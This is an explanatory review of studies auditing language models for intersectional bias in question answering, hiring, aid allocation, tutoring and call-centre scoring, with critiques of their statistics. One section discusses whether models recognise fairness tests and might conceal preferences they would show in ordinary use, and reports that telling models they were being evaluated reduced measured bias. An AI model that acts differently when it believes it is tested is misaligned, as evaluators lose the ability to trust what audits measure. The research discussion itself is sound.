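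Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested six models on the BBQ questions that combine race with gender or economic status. They kept only items in which the two people differ in both respects, such as a Latino taxi driver and a White dentist. That left 5,232 questions on race and gender and 2,880 on race and status. The table shows how often each model was right.

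| Model | Ambiguous: race and gender | Ambiguous: race and status | Disambiguated: race and gender | Disambiguated: race and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24% | 46% | 74% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99% | 82% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 90% | 91% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99% | 91% | 93% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 89% | 92% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 89% | 90% | 75% |

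Five of the models almost always declined to guess in the ambiguous items on race and gender, which left very few mistakes to analyse. BBQ's bias score for ambiguous items makes this harder to see. Let $n_{\text{named}}$ be the number of answers that name a person and $n_{\text{stereo}}$ the number of those that fit the stereotype. The score is

$$(1-\text{accuracy})\left(\frac{2\,n_{\text{stereo}}}{n_{\text{named}}}-1\right)$$

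The first factor shrinks the score when mistakes are rare. The second is 0 if the mistakes are balanced and 1 if they all follow the stereotype. No model scored above 0.05, but the scores were low for different reasons. Llama-3 named someone in 76% of the race and gender items, but its score of 0.01 implies that only about 51% of those guesses followed the stereotype. Gemma-3's score of 0.05 on the race and status items implies that about 64% of its guesses did, but it named someone in only 18% of those items.

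### Stereotypes that seem to point both ways

The disambiguated items are more informative because the model should name someone. Boufaied and colleagues divided them into items whose correct answer fits a stereotype and items whose correct answer contradicts one.

| Model | Race and status: fits | Race and status: contradicts | Race and gender: fits | Race and gender: contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
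| Llama-3-8B | 72% | 61% | 74% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76% | 58% | 83% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 67% | 91% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76% | 66% | 93% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 67% | 92% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% | 67% | 90% | 97% |

When the truth contradicted the stereotype, all six models did worse on race and status, by 10 to 18 points, but five of the six did better on race and gender. Boufaied and colleagues conclude that the effect of stereotypes changes direction depending on which identities are combined.

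The first half of that finding looks solid, but the second half may not be real. For all six models, the published values in the last column above match a separate bias score to two decimal places. The two figures measure different things, so one may be a copying error. Even if both are right, the reversal depends on few items. Overall accuracy on race and gender is almost the same as accuracy on the items that fit a stereotype, which is possible only if the other items are a small share of the total (for Llama-3, about 6% at most).

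That separate score can also mislead, because a model that makes no mistakes will score close to 1 if nearly all the correct answers fit a stereotype. Five models score close to 1 on race and gender, which the researchers take as a strong tendency towards stereotyped answers.

The choice of items also makes interactions hard to find. If a model wrongly picks the Latino taxi driver over the White dentist, the cause could be his ethnicity, his job or the two together. Items in which the two people differ in only one respect would help separate these explanations. BBQ contains many such items, but Boufaied and colleagues left them out.

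They also calculated two of the subgroup measures described earlier, with opposite results. The weighted gap of Kearns and colleagues never exceeded 0.03. A low value was almost guaranteed because 15 racial labels and two genders make up to 30 subgroups, and a 50-point gap in a subgroup with a thirtieth of the data has a weighted value of only 0.017. Differential fairness, which compares subgroups by ratio, ranged from 0.36 to 1.11 on the disambiguated items about race and status. The highest value, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, means that one subgroup got some outcome three times as often as another. On race and gender, differential fairness was 2.37 for Llama-3. It was infinite for the other five models because at least one subgroup never got the favourable answer. Adding a small constant to each count, as Foulds and colleagues do, would have kept the ratio finite.

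The ratios are hard to interpret because Boufaied and colleagues define the favourable answer by the question's wording, not by what is true in the story. If the stories attribute more thefts to some subgroups than to others, a model that answers correctly will look unfair.

Finally, each model answered 448 of the questions 20 times, and a question was flagged if at least one answer was a stereotyped mistake. All 112 ambiguous negative questions were flagged for Llama-3, compared with 12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and none for Claude Sonnet 4. Nearly all of them would also have been flagged for a model that picked among the three answers at random, so Llama-3's result is consistent with either guessing or strong prejudice.

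### Adding an identity to an existing question

A more direct way to study combinations is to add an identity to a question and see whether the answer changes. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this on a large scale. Its benchmark, ComFair, starts with items about one attribute from BBQ and three other collections. GPT-5.2 then inserts one or more further labels for age, gender or race. For example, an item about a man and a woman choosing their college majors becomes one about an Asian man and an Asian woman, and nothing else changes.

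This produced 163,423 items with two attributes and 315,643 with more. GPT-5.2 also screened out implausible results, such as a child who gets promoted at work. Experts then checked a tenth of the rest and approved 93.5% of those they checked. If that sample is typical, about 31,000 of the 479,066 items are faulty.

ComFair has four tasks. In *recognition*, the model judges whether a statement is biased, and in *selection* it picks an answer, as in BBQ. Both use F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses the right items or picks wrong ones. In *continuation*, the model continues a text that contains a harmful stereotype, and in *conversation* it replies to one. For these two tasks, GPT-5.2 rates the bias in the model's text from 0 to 100. The table shows how the scores of ten models changed when the researchers added a race to items about gender.

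| Task | Adding "White" | Adding "Black" |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition (higher is better) | −0.118 to +0.072 | 0 to +0.170 |
| Selection (higher is better) | −0.024 to +0.024 | −0.013 to +0.027 |
| Continuation (lower is better) | +1.0 to +11.4 | −9.2 to +4.5 |
| Conversation (lower is better) | −1.7 to +0.6 | −2.6 to +0.8 |

In the selection items, both people get the same new label, so the item still tests gender, but within one racial group. Comparing the Black and White versions is therefore close to comparing two conditional gaps, which is how an auditor finds an interaction. However, the scores measure how much a model stereotypes, not whether it favours men or women.

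Results for selection and conversation hardly changed. In continuation, all ten models wrote more biased text when "White" was added, and the increase was larger than with "Black" in each case. In recognition, nine models improved when "Black" was added and the tenth did not change. One possible reason is that developers have trained models to be careful with text about Black people, and this care extends to gender stereotypes in the same text.

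The comparison between White and Black is more reliable than the individual changes. People who rated the continuations agreed with GPT-5.2 on the direction of 35 of 40 changes, and they also found more bias in all ten models after "White" was added. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratings matched on 32. But in the six models for which the paper gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores, adding "Black" always reduced bias, while GPT-5.2's scores showed an increase in four of them.

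Zhang and colleagues also count how many individual answers changed. *Aggravation* is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, and *masking* is the share of originally wrong answers that became correct. When they added "Black" to the recognition items, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went wrong on 34% of the items it had got right and corrected 44% of those it had got wrong. The average score would not show most of these changes. But a model that is unsure about an item may change its answer after any small edit, so changes in both directions are not necessarily due to race.

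No change isn't necessarily a good sign either. Qwen3-8B gave the same answers to these items with or without a race, scoring 0.891 both times. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached the same score after either addition. Both results would make sense if the models called nearly every statement biased.

The researchers inserted "standing" in place of a race in the selection task to test whether any extra word would have the same effect. Across five models, F1 changed by an average of −0.008 with "standing", +0.025 with "White" and +0.102 with "Black". This is a good control that more audits should include, but it's unclear how it relates to the main results. "Black" raised GPT-5-mini's score by 0.20 in this test. The model had already scored 0.988 in the main one and F1 can't exceed 1, so the items or the scoring must have been different. The two Qwen models' scores barely changed with "Black".

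The paper reports that model rankings often became unstable as attributes were added, and in several settings they were less stable with three or more attributes than with two. The published scores for race and gender look steadier. In the continuation task, the rank correlation between the original gender items and the versions with a race added is about 0.9 for both "White" and "Black", so someone using these scores to choose a model would have made much the same choice without the added race.

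### Confidence as well as correctness

A model can answer correctly for every group but with less confidence for some. WinoIdentity, a benchmark by Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), tests for this with sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, usually named by their jobs. The model chooses which person the pronoun refers to, and the researchers measure the probability it assigns to that choice. They add identity labels to one of the two people and combine these with gender, producing 245,700 prompts.

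Across the five models tested, confidence differed between identities by up to 40%, with large differences for body type, sexual orientation and economic status. Confidence was lowest for people with two disadvantaged identities in jobs that went against the stereotype. But labels for privileged groups also lowered confidence, so part of the drop probably comes from the unusual wording, since writers rarely mention that a doctor is White or rich. Testing a neutral word like "standing" would also help show how much of the drop comes from wording.

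### Simpler explanations for poorer and disabled students

Unlike a stereotyped answer in BBQ, which is clearly wrong, an explanation can be correct and still treat a student as less able. *Compounding Disadvantage* had four models explain mathematics, physics and chemistry problems to 100 imaginary students from India and 100 from the United States. The Indian profiles gave caste, type of college, location, language of schooling, school board, gender, income and disability. The American profiles gave race and type of school instead of caste, language of schooling and school board.

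Three standard formulas estimated the US school grade level of each explanation, mainly from the length of its words and sentences. The table shows the average level of two of the models' explanations for problems from India's engineering entrance exam.

| Model and country | High income | Low income | Not disabled | Disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, India | 11.11 | 10.68 | 11.13 | 10.63 |
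| GPT-4o-mini, United States | 11.30 | 10.65 | 11.57 | 10.70 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B, India | 12.57 | 11.22 | 11.79 | 11.98 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B, United States | 12.86 | 11.28 | 12.53 | 12.10 |

Income had the most consistent effect. All four models gave poorer students significantly simpler explanations on at least one set of problems, and Qwen's gap was well over a full grade. Disability usually had the same effect, but GPT-OSS-20B wrote slightly more complex explanations for disabled students, and so did Qwen for disabled Indian students. Most comparisons between castes or races were not significant, with exceptions that included several racial differences in Qwen's explanations for American students.

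The paper also reports that the most complex explanations of one set of problems all went to Indian students educated in English, but its list of the highest-scoring profiles includes several students educated in Hindi or a regional language. The averages do show a smaller effect in the same direction. For example, Qwen's explanations of the entrance exam problems had an average complexity score of 12.12 for students taught in English and 11.49 for the others.

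A clear explanation in short sentences may be better than a more complex one, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. They object that the models had no information about what any student knew, so they were inferring ability from income and disability. The objection is fair, but the prompt encouraged that inference by asking for an explanation suited to the student's background and giving only demographic details. The effect might be smaller for a student who mentions in passing that they are poor.

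### Do the disadvantages add up or multiply?

The paper reports a gap of up to 2.55 grades between the most privileged and most marginalised students, and disadvantages that compound "non-additively", but both claims need qualifying.

None of the detailed tables shows where the 2.55 comes from, and the gaps they report between combinations of two attributes are smaller. If the figure compares two students who differ in all five attributes of the paper's largest experiment, it's also imprecise. That experiment had 3,444 explanations for up to 288 combinations of gender, college, income, caste and disability, or about 12 for each. Individual explanations vary by about two grades, so the margin of error on a gap between two combinations would be around 1.7 grades in either direction.

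The tables do allow a check for interaction, which the paper doesn't make. Here are GPT-4o-mini's average grades by income and disability:

| | Not disabled | Disabled |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 11.33 | 10.70 |
| Low income | 10.65 | 9.87 |

Disability lowers the grade by 0.63 among high-income students, and low income lowers it by 0.68 among students without a disability. Adding these effects gives an expected gap of 1.31 between high-income students without a disability and low-income students with one. The actual gap is 1.46. The remaining 0.15 is the interaction between disability and income, but its margin of error is about 0.34 if the explanations are independent, so it can't be distinguished from zero.

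Low income and attending a state college instead of an Indian Institute of Technology do slightly less harm together than the sum of their separate effects. Those effects add up to 1.30 grades, but the actual gap is 1.15. The paper also highlights that disability lowered the grade by 1.06 for students from the Scheduled Tribes, compared with 0.74 for students from the general category, a difference of 0.32 with a margin of error of about 0.47.

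So the experiment that crosses all five attributes can be used to distinguish interactions between attributes from additive effects, and for these pairs the effects are mostly additive. The main audit is much less suitable for this because its 100 Indian profiles cover about 2% of the 5,184 possible combinations, and its American sample is lopsided, with 83 rural students and 66 at Ivy League universities. The grades vary more as the researchers add attributes to the profile, which they count as evidence of compounding, but purely additive effects would also increase the variation.

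Poor disabled students got explanations almost one and a half grade levels simpler than rich students without a disability did, even though there was no clear interaction between income and disability. An audit of income or disability alone would have found a gap about half as large.

### The same decision with different reasons

When a model helps reject an applicant, it may also write the explanation the applicant receives. Two equally qualified applicants could both be rejected, but one might learn what experience to gain before applying again while the other gets a single vague sentence. An audit that compares only decisions would miss this difference.

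*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested whether models explain the same decision differently depending on a person's identity. Veldanda fixed the decision in the prompt and asked the model only to justify it. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did this for 80 scenarios on hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a name or other identity cue. Veldanda compared the explanations on eight measures, including word count, number of distinct reasons, emotional tone, reading difficulty and *hedging*, the use of cautious words such as "might".

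One measure needs more explanation. To find out whether an explanation really depends on the decision, Veldanda also asked the model to justify the opposite decision in the same case. If the reasons for rejecting and for hiring someone are almost the same, the explanation is generic. The measure turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculates how far apart they are:

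$$1-\cos(\text{explanation},\ \text{explanation of the opposite decision})$$

A disparity on this measure means that one person's explanation depended more on the decision than the other's.

The two explanations in a pair differed by an average of 30 words and two grade levels in reading difficulty. The medians were lower, at 13.5 words and 1.3 grade levels, so a few pairs with very large differences raise the averages. The differences in length were 5.9 times as large for Qwen3 32B as for Llama 3.3 70B. The differences were statistically significant on all eight measures, with p-values below $10^{-62}$.

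Those p-values are almost no evidence of bias. Veldanda tested whether the typical size of the differences, ignoring direction, was above zero. Any two texts that aren't identical will differ a little in length or tone, so practically any set of pairs would give a significant result. Explanations for two White men with different names probably would too, and the study needs that comparison. If changing a White man's name to a Black woman's made more difference than changing it to another White man's, identity would be the likely cause.

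The study also looks at the direction of differences and finds that the disadvantages differ by race, gender and age. This is a better basis for claims about who gets the worse explanation. The study provides little evidence about combinations of attributes, because only seven of the 80 scenarios varied more than one.

### Asking the model to explain fairly

Veldanda then tried two instructions on the models with the largest disparities, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 120B. The *blind* instruction told the model to ignore personal characteristics and reason only from the facts. The *fairness* instruction asked for equally detailed and respectful explanations for everyone.

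Disparities in how far an explanation depended on the decision fell by 78–95%, but disparities in style, such as length and tone, did not fall significantly. Veldanda suggests that models learn stylistic inequality during pretraining and that an instruction can't undo it.

A simpler explanation is that much of the measured difference in style had nothing to do with identity. If two texts always differ by a few words, asking for fairness won't make them identical. The improvement on the other measure is ambiguous. It could mean that both people now get specific reasons, or that both now get equally generic ones, and Veldanda acknowledges that the measure can't distinguish these cases. Someone would have to read the explanations to find out.

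### Tone in career advice

*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) examined advice that people seek for themselves. The researchers wrote 30 requests for career advice and put one of eight introductions before each, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". The introductions covered every combination of younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B were told to answer in a fixed format of 120 to 150 words, to keep differences in length from affecting the other measures.

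Neither model refused any request, so an audit of refusals alone would have found no disparity. But GPT-4 hedged significantly more when it advised younger men, and Llama's emotional tone varied more widely across the identities.

Because the design includes all eight combinations, it can measure interactions. More hedging towards younger men isn't by itself evidence of an interaction, since GPT-4 might hedge slightly more with younger people and slightly more with men. It's also unclear who is worse off. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues worry that people are less likely to act on cautious advice, but "you might ask for a raise" can be better advice than "ask for a raise". With one answer per request and fewer than 150 words in each, a single extra "might" changes the hedging rate by about 0.7 per 100 words. Both models are also old now.

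### Praise that does harm

Tone measures can also score harmful text as friendly. Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) designed *ABLEIST* to find harms that disability scholars describe, some of which sound like compliments. A recruiter might call a blind applicant inspiring for having finished university, credit her with superhuman determination, or recommend hiring her because she would make the company look diverse. A program that counts positive and negative words, like the one used in both studies above, would probably score all three remarks as positive.

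In one study, six models wrote about candidates in 2,820 hiring scenarios that varied disability, gender, nationality and caste. Harmful content increased significantly when the candidate was disabled. Some kinds, particularly treating the person as a token of diversity, increased sharply again when a disabled candidate also belonged to a marginalised gender or caste. Many models also failed to detect these harms when asked to, which is a problem for any audit that uses a language model as the judge.

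The finding for caste is compatible with the audit of Indian personas, where a broad search found few interactions involving caste. The persona audit looked for departures from an additive prediction, and a harm that increases with each added identity may be purely additive. The tasks also differed, since a model rating a person's anxiety has little opportunity to describe someone as a diversity hire.

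### From test prompts to reported harm

Researchers wrote or adapted the prompts in all of these tests and chose which identities to combine. A 2026 analysis instead examines harm described in about 5,300 reports of AI incidents. Such reports can draw attention to identity combinations that no benchmark includes.

They can't show how often language models cause those harms. The analysis covers all kinds of AI, so a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match counts alongside a chatbot's insult. Nobody knows how many people used the systems without incident, and harm to some groups is probably more likely to reach a reporter than harm to others. A language model also coded the reports, and it may have missed or misread the identities involved, as the models in *ABLEIST* missed harms in hiring text.

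## How the design of an audit affects its result

Some of the disagreement between audits of the same model, such as the opposite gender gaps in GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores and callbacks, may come from differences in how the tests were designed. To find out, an auditor has to give the same models the same cases and change one feature of the test at a time.

### Rating people alone or side by side

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested fourteen language models on requests for charitable aid. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, and added names that signalled one of four racial groups and one of two genders. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals together, or divided $10,000 among several people.

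When models rated appeals one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When models ranked the appeals, Asian claimants came 0.067 places behind White claimants, or about one place in every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places behind, which was just within the margin of error, and Black claimants did about as well as White claimants. So the direction of bias can change with the format, but the effects are small, and the reversal is clear only for Asian claimants.

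The amount of money each person received depended more on how obvious the comparison was. In a *transparent* comparison, everyone tells the same story under a different name, and the typical model gave everyone an equal share every time. In a *disguised* comparison, each person has a different story, and the stories rotate so that no group gets better ones overall. Disguising the comparison reduced equal splits by race to 2% and raised the average racial gap from $36 to $121.

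Lukk concludes that audits with identical cases understate disparities. That may be true, but the $121 figure averages the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, and chance alone will produce gaps once awards vary. If awards varied by a standard deviation of $500 for reasons unrelated to race, two groups of 120 claimants would differ by about $50 on average even without bias. Comparing people of the same group would show how much of the $121 is due to chance, but the benchmark does not include such a comparison.

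The format of the task can also change which subgroup ranks lowest. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested models on anonymised résumés that still contained cultural clues to ethnicity and gender. Indian candidates ranked lowest when models compared two résumés, and Malay women ranked lowest when models scored résumés and drew up a shortlist.

### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether Lukk's reversal occurs in decisions that regulators watch more closely. Their five models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applications in groups of four. There were four kinds of ranking:

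| Ranking | What differs between the applications |
|---|---|
| Race, matched | Only the name, one for each racial group |
| Hobby or neighbourhood, matched | Only that detail, with names from one group |
| Race, disguised | The name's race and the quality of the application |
| Placebo, disguised | Quality, with all names from one group |

In the disguised rankings, each race appears equally often at each level of quality and in each place on the list. The placebo rankings divide names from the same group into arbitrary pseudo-groups. Any gap between these pseudo-groups is a false positive, so the placebo rankings show how often the method produces false positives.

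The researchers also planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. The analysis measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not distinguish gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 from zero. Lukk's ranking gaps are about as small as those last two.

The main analysis had 36 planned contrasts. It compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White applicants, and women with men, in each combination of three domains and three formats. None of the contrasts was significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged results, but this doesn't mean that every gap was zero. Models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White applicants in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, each about half of Lukk's figure. The lending result would have been significant as a single test, with a p-value of about 0.003.

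An *equivalence test* provides better evidence that a gap is absent or small. The auditor first chooses a gap that would matter, then checks whether the data rule out one that large. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's largest gaps as their limits. The advantage for Black applicants in hiring ratings was at most 0.084 points, just under the limit of 0.090. Their first set of hiring rankings was too small to rule out a gap of 0.067 places, so they added 600 rankings per model, which lowered the bound to 0.052. They decided this after seeing the first estimate, and they report it separately. The rankings could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.13 places in lending and 0.23 places in triage.

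Another weakness of the ranking bound is that it compares Black applicants with White applicants, while the claimants who lost places in Lukk's study were Asian. The main planned test also concerned Black applicants. The audit found no significant penalty for Asian applicants either, but its published bound doesn't rule out a penalty as large as the one Lukk reported.

### Why the two studies might disagree

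Lukk suggests that comparing people side by side reveals biases that rating them individually misses. Vohra and Ravikiran suggest the cause could instead be something specific to the aid appeals, or Lukk's ranking instructions, which did not allow ties. A model that has to rank identical applications must choose arbitrarily, and may favour whichever comes first.

The ban on ties probably explains little. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit could tie applications that differed but never did, and the models in Lukk's audit tried to tie only 0.06% of disguised race comparisons. Yet by Vohra and Ravikiran's recalculation, Lukk's gap for Asian claimants was larger in disguised rankings (0.075 places) than in transparent ones (0.050).

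The appeals themselves are a better candidate, but the evidence is weak. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's appeals to their five models, Black claimants again did better in ratings and Asian claimants worse in rankings. Both margins of error included zero, and two results would both match in direction by chance one time in four. The safest conclusion is that Lukk's reversal doesn't hold for every kind of decision. It is still uncertain whether the reversal is real for charitable aid.

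### The order of the list

Being listed first gave an advantage of 0.11 places in Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings. That is about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, although the difference between the two is within the margin of error. The paper's title, which says that the audit decides the verdict, therefore slightly overstates the evidence.

Rotating the order of applicants stops this advantage from favouring any group in the audit, but an employer might not rotate its list. All the Black applicants in this test had the surname Washington or Jefferson. An employer who listed applicants alphabetically would put those named Washington near the end.

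Labels can have a similar effect. In *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained on lists of candidates did best when the right résumé came first out of 15, largely because the first résumé always had the label "A". An auditor should therefore shuffle the labels as well as the order.

### An effect of wording that wasn't there

Vohra and Ravikiran also reworded the rating instructions in two ways for part of the hiring test. At first, both rewordings seemed to turn a tiny advantage for Black applicants into a large disadvantage. The table shows the average ratings and the gap that the applications alone would produce.

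| Instructions | Black names | White names | Gap | Gap due to the applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.20 | 3.15 | +0.05 | 0 |
| First rewording | 3.01 | 3.43 | −0.42 | −0.43 |
| Second rewording | 3.05 | 3.48 | −0.43 | −0.44 |
| First rewording, balanced | 3.23 | 3.17 | +0.06 | 0 |
| Second rewording, balanced | 3.27 | 3.24 | +0.03 | 0 |

The smaller test assigned names to applications in a fixed rotation, and because of a quirk in the arithmetic, each application was paired with only some of the names. Black names ended up on weaker applications. When the researchers gave every application the same number of names from each group, the effect disappeared. The audit was designed to prevent unequal mixes, the problem described in the section on conditional parity, but the rotation created them.

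These two paraphrases made no detectable difference, but wording can matter when it changes the question. The models in Lukk's audit gave more to people whose need had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to people who had caused it themselves, such as by quitting a job. Under the original instructions, which referred only to "funding priority", the typical gap in one set of comparisons was $165. It rose to $280 when the instructions mentioned who would benefit most and to $381 when they mentioned who was most deserving. The interaction effect that Rahul and colleagues reported for queer transgender personas also changed with the wording.

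### When a model recognises the test

A model might recognise a fairness test and hide a preference it would show in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier requests and asked what each request was for. They asked once with a list of five possible purposes, including a fairness test, and once as an open question.

| Ranking | Models tied all four | Chose "fairness test" from the list | Described a fairness test in their own words |
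|---|---|---|---|
| Race, matched | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Hobby or neighbourhood, matched | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Race, disguised | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Placebo, disguised | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The list greatly exaggerates how often models recognise a fairness test. They chose "fairness test" for 74% of the placebo rankings, which contain no racial comparison. The open question gives the more believable result that models recognise matched comparisons but rarely disguised ones. But this result also depends on which question is asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that a prompt which reveals recognition well in one model can do little better than chance in another.

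Recognising a test doesn't show that a model concealed anything. The models also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby, where they had no racial preference to hide, and a tie is the right answer when two applications are equally good. Every matched ranking used applications that were identical in content and easy to recognise as a test, so the experiment can't show whether the models tied them because they were equally good or to hide a preference. The matched rankings therefore provide no estimate of racial preference.

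Lukk gives three possible explanations for the equal splits. The models may detect the audit, the prompts may resemble bias tests in the training data, or the models may just be treating equal cases equally. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) also discusses resemblance to training data. It found that prompts that look like tests change measured gender bias, and argues that this can happen without models being aware that they are being tested.

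The best evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour comes from telling models they are being tested. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias in almost all the models that received it. That bias came from the models' own values and was unrelated to the user's race or gender. The note may also have worked as a hint to be careful. A demographic audit could use the same method, preferably with a second note, for comparison, that asks for care without mentioning a test.

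### Names, labels and dialect

Most of these audits signal identity with a name. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used four kinds of cue in prompts from users seeking advice on health, salaries and the law. The prompts gave a first name, stated the user's race or gender, included an earlier conversation, or used African American English. The study covered 14.8 million prompts and three models.

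The choice of cue often changed which group appeared better off. For race, the study found at least one statistically clear reversal between cues in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. An audit using only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial gap 32% of the time and the gender gap 23% of the time. Many gaps were close to zero, especially for names and earlier conversations, so some of these disagreements matter little in practice.

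One reason is that models often don't detect the cue. Tonneau and colleagues asked them to guess the user's race, with "unknown" as an option. The table shows how often two models identified the user as Black when the prompt contained a cue that the user was Black.

| Cue | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99% | 99% |
| First name | 5–11% | 9–36% |
| Dialect | 15% | 10% |
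| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

An audit that finds no gap between names may show only that the names were a weak signal of demographic group, although a model may pick up more from a name than its output shows. Vohra and Ravikiran didn't check what their models inferred from the names, so a weak signal could partly explain their result.

Dialect has the opposite problem, because it changes the wording of the request itself. The third model, OLMo2-7B, never identified a user writing in African American English as Black, yet dialect produced larger racial gaps in this model than in the other two, probably because the model was reacting to the wording. The gap still matters because Black users who write this way get different answers, much as a neutral rule can have a disparate impact. But correcting how the model treats race would not necessarily remove the gap.

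Explicit labels do not always produce more careful answers. Lukk cites work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues in which models spoke well of African Americans when asked directly, but made negative associations with their dialect. By contrast, *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found more bias when the prompt called someone a dialect speaker than when the person wrote in dialect. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), naming the language varieties and ethnic groups also strengthened stereotyped associations, most of all in larger models. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race in the United States and paid less attention to regional speech in Europe.

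*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues across seven models. The models' answers were highly correlated across cues, but the differences between groups sometimes varied with the cue and were larger for the most explicit cues. Few users begin by stating their race, so an audit of a chatbot should give more weight to cues that appear in ordinary conversations. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting results for each cue separately instead of pooling them, which seems right.

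### Small edits to call-centre transcripts

Some call centres use language models to judge how well their staff handle calls. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) gave 18 models 3,000 real transcripts with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the employee had greeted the customer. They then changed one detail and counted how often the answer reversed.

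| Change | Answers reversed |
|---|---|
| None, same prompt repeated | 3.8% |
| Name suggesting another ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Name and pronouns of another gender | 6.8% |
| More or less polite wording | 6.9% |
| More or less formal wording | 7.1% |
| Name and phrases suggesting another ethnicity | 9.7% |
| Different notes from past coaching | 16.4% |

The researchers treat reversals as unfairness when they occur more often than they do when the same prompt is repeated. But repeating a prompt measures only randomness, and a model that always answers the same prompt the same way can still react to any small edit. Claude 3.5 Haiku never changed its answer when the prompt stayed the same, yet it reversed 10.6% of answers on average when a detail changed. Changing the name reversed fewer answers than changing the politeness, which suggests that much of the effect may have nothing to do with ethnicity.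 Swapping one name for another from the same ethnic group would have tested this. The reversal rate also combines changes in both directions, so it doesn't show which group did worse.

The result for the coaching notes is more worrying. If a prejudiced manager wrote unfair notes about an employee, the model could repeat that judgement in the next review. An audit that swaps names but leaves out the notes would not detect this.

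An instruction to be fair reduced reversals in seven of eight models, by up to 4.2 percentage points, and slightly increased them in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice in India, also found that such an instruction usually reduced bias but increased it in GLM 5.1. An audit done without the employer's own instructions may therefore not describe the system the employer uses.

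### What to look for in an audit report

A reader can check most of these problems without rerunning the audit:

- The audit should use the same task, instructions and kind of output as the real system. A result for ratings doesn't cover rankings. (Vohra and Ravikiran did find similar results when models answered through software commands instead of text.)
- Each group should have had the same applications in the same positions, including in any smaller follow-up test.
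- A placebo should show how large a gap arises without any difference in identity, and a planted disparity should show that the audit can detect a gap of the size in dispute.
- The report should say which comparisons the auditors chose in advance, how many they made and how small a gap they could have detected.
- It should give results for each identity cue, with evidence that the model noticed it.
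- It should say how many answers could have revealed a preference. Ties on identical applications reveal none, and a BBQ score may rest on a handful of mistakes. Whole-number ratings need extra care because rounding can create an interaction.
- Subgroups need their own results. Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 contrasts cover race and gender separately, although their names would allow a test of the two combined. Lukk did compare Black and White men and women directly, but only in transparent comparisons, where the typical model gave everyone the same amount.

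## Multicalibration: correcting scores group by group

A developer who learns that a model's scores are wrong for some group can correct the scores without changing the model. This requires past cases with known outcomes, but no access to the model's internals. It works for scores that are probabilities, such as the chance that an applicant will do a job well or that a model's answer is right.

A probability score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the event happens. Of all the days with an 80% chance of rain in the forecast, it should rain on 80%. With $S$ for the score and $Y$ for the true outcome, the condition is

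$$P(Y=1 \mid S=v) = v \quad \text{for every score } v$$

Where equalised odds compares people with the same true outcome, calibration compares cases with the same score.

### Calibrated overall, wrong within a group

A calibrated score can still be misleading for a particular kind of case. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that answers questions about US state capitals and supplies citations for theorems in functional analysis. Suppose all its answers get a score of 0.8, but 95% of the capitals are right and only 65% of the citations. With equal numbers of each, the score is perfectly calibrated overall, but anyone who relies on it for citations will trust them too much.

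Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, imagine a lender that gives every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying. The score is calibrated for the community as a whole, so an auditor who checks calibration only by community won't notice that members who would almost certainly repay get the same low score as everyone else in it.

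### Multicalibration and multiaccuracy

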